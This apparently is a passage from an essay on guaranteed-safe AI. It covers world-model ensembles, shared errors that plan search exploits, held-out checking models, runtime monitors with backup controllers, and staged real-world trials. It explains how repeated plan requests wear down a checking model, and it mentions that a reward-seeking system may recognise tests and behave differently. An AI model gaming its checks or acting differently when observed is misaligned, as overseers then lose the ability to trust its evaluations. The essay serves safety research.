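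The argument about reward-seeking doesn't apply to a fixed search procedure that only compares plans, because it doesn't acquire motives through training. But the plans undergo a similar kind of selection. Suppose 1,000 plans score well in one model. Of these, 100 would work, 890 exploit errors found only in that model, and 10 exploit an error that all the available models share. A planner that picks one at random will fail nine times in ten. If it also requires success in several other models, it rejects the 890, and a random pick from the remaining 110 fails one time in eleven.

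Planners usually pick the highest-scoring plan, however. If the ten shared exploits score higher than the plans that work, the planner will choose one of them every time, with or without the extra models. The extra models will make the choice look safer, because they all predict success. Their agreement is therefore better evidence for a plan that an engineer wrote without consulting the models than for the winner of a search through a million plans.

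### Building and testing a set of models

Boeing's experiments with the underwater vehicle showed that the number of models doesn't reveal whether they are independent, so independence has to come from how people build them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests having language models write world models as programs that people can read. This would make it easy to produce hundreds of them, but if one language model wrote them all, they might share its errors. Using different language models would help less if they were trained on much the same text. Using separate teams, different kinds of data and different simplifying assumptions is more promising but costs more.

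Engineers can measure part of the overlap in the models' errors by having every model predict events with known outcomes and checking how often the models make the same mistake. If they often do, adding more models from the same source won't help much. The check covers only the kinds of events in the records, so it can show that the models are too similar but can't prove that their errors are independent in the situations the planner will face.

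Bengio's approach faces this problem in a different form, because all its theories come from one body of data. Ideally, the theories would make different predictions wherever the data don't settle the answer, so the planner could recognize its uncertainty. More computing power should bring the neural network closer to this ideal. The learned robot simulators described earlier often fell short of it because their separate predictions agreed closely but were wrong. A useful test would be to remove all examples of some known danger from the data and see whether any plausible theory still allows for it.

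At least one model should be kept out of planning and used only to check the resulting plans. If this held-out model misses 5% of dangerous plans, the misses are independent, and the planner keeps proposing new dangerous plans until one passes, there is a 64% chance that one will pass within the first 20 attempts. A rejection should therefore stop the search until people understand what went wrong. If they simply ask for another plan, or if engineers use the held-out model's verdicts to revise the other models, the held-out model becomes part of the search.

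A program can easily find plans on which the models disagree, but finding errors they share requires information from outside the set, because the models agree where those errors occur. One way to find shared errors is to search for plans with suspiciously good results and check them against laws that must hold, such as conservation of energy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes automated testing tools that choose each new input based on the system's last answer, and some of these tools also examine the system's internal states. Engineers could use similar tools on the world models to look for high-scoring plans that depend on a single untested assumption. They could then test that assumption in a small experiment before anyone acts on such a plan.

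Some errors will remain, so the system also needs a way to detect them during use. Ammann describes a monitor that checks whether incoming observations fit the model, and a backup controller that can take over from the main one. For a robot, the backup might be to stop and sit down. The combination of monitor and backup would need its own guarantee, and it works only if the first signs of trouble appear early enough and the backup is safe in a situation the model failed to predict. A grid controller, for instance, can't just switch off, because that would cause the blackout it is supposed to prevent.

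Low-stakes tests in the real world come closest to what roboticists do with hardware. A team could let a planner manage one building, then a street, then a town, and correct the models after each stage, so that each new situation stays close to one the team has already observed. However, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that a system may detect features unique to a test and behave differently there. A reward-seeking system would have a reason to do so, because it would try to satisfy whatever grader it believed was in charge. Tests are therefore more informative when the system can't easily tell them from normal operation.

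A low-stakes trial can also miss a danger that appears only at larger scale. A controller that has run one town's power without trouble has not been tested on the slow swings of power that can build up between distant regions of a large grid. Before expanding, the team would have to rely on models of those swings. It could check the models against records of past disturbances, but those records would not show how the new controller affects the swings.
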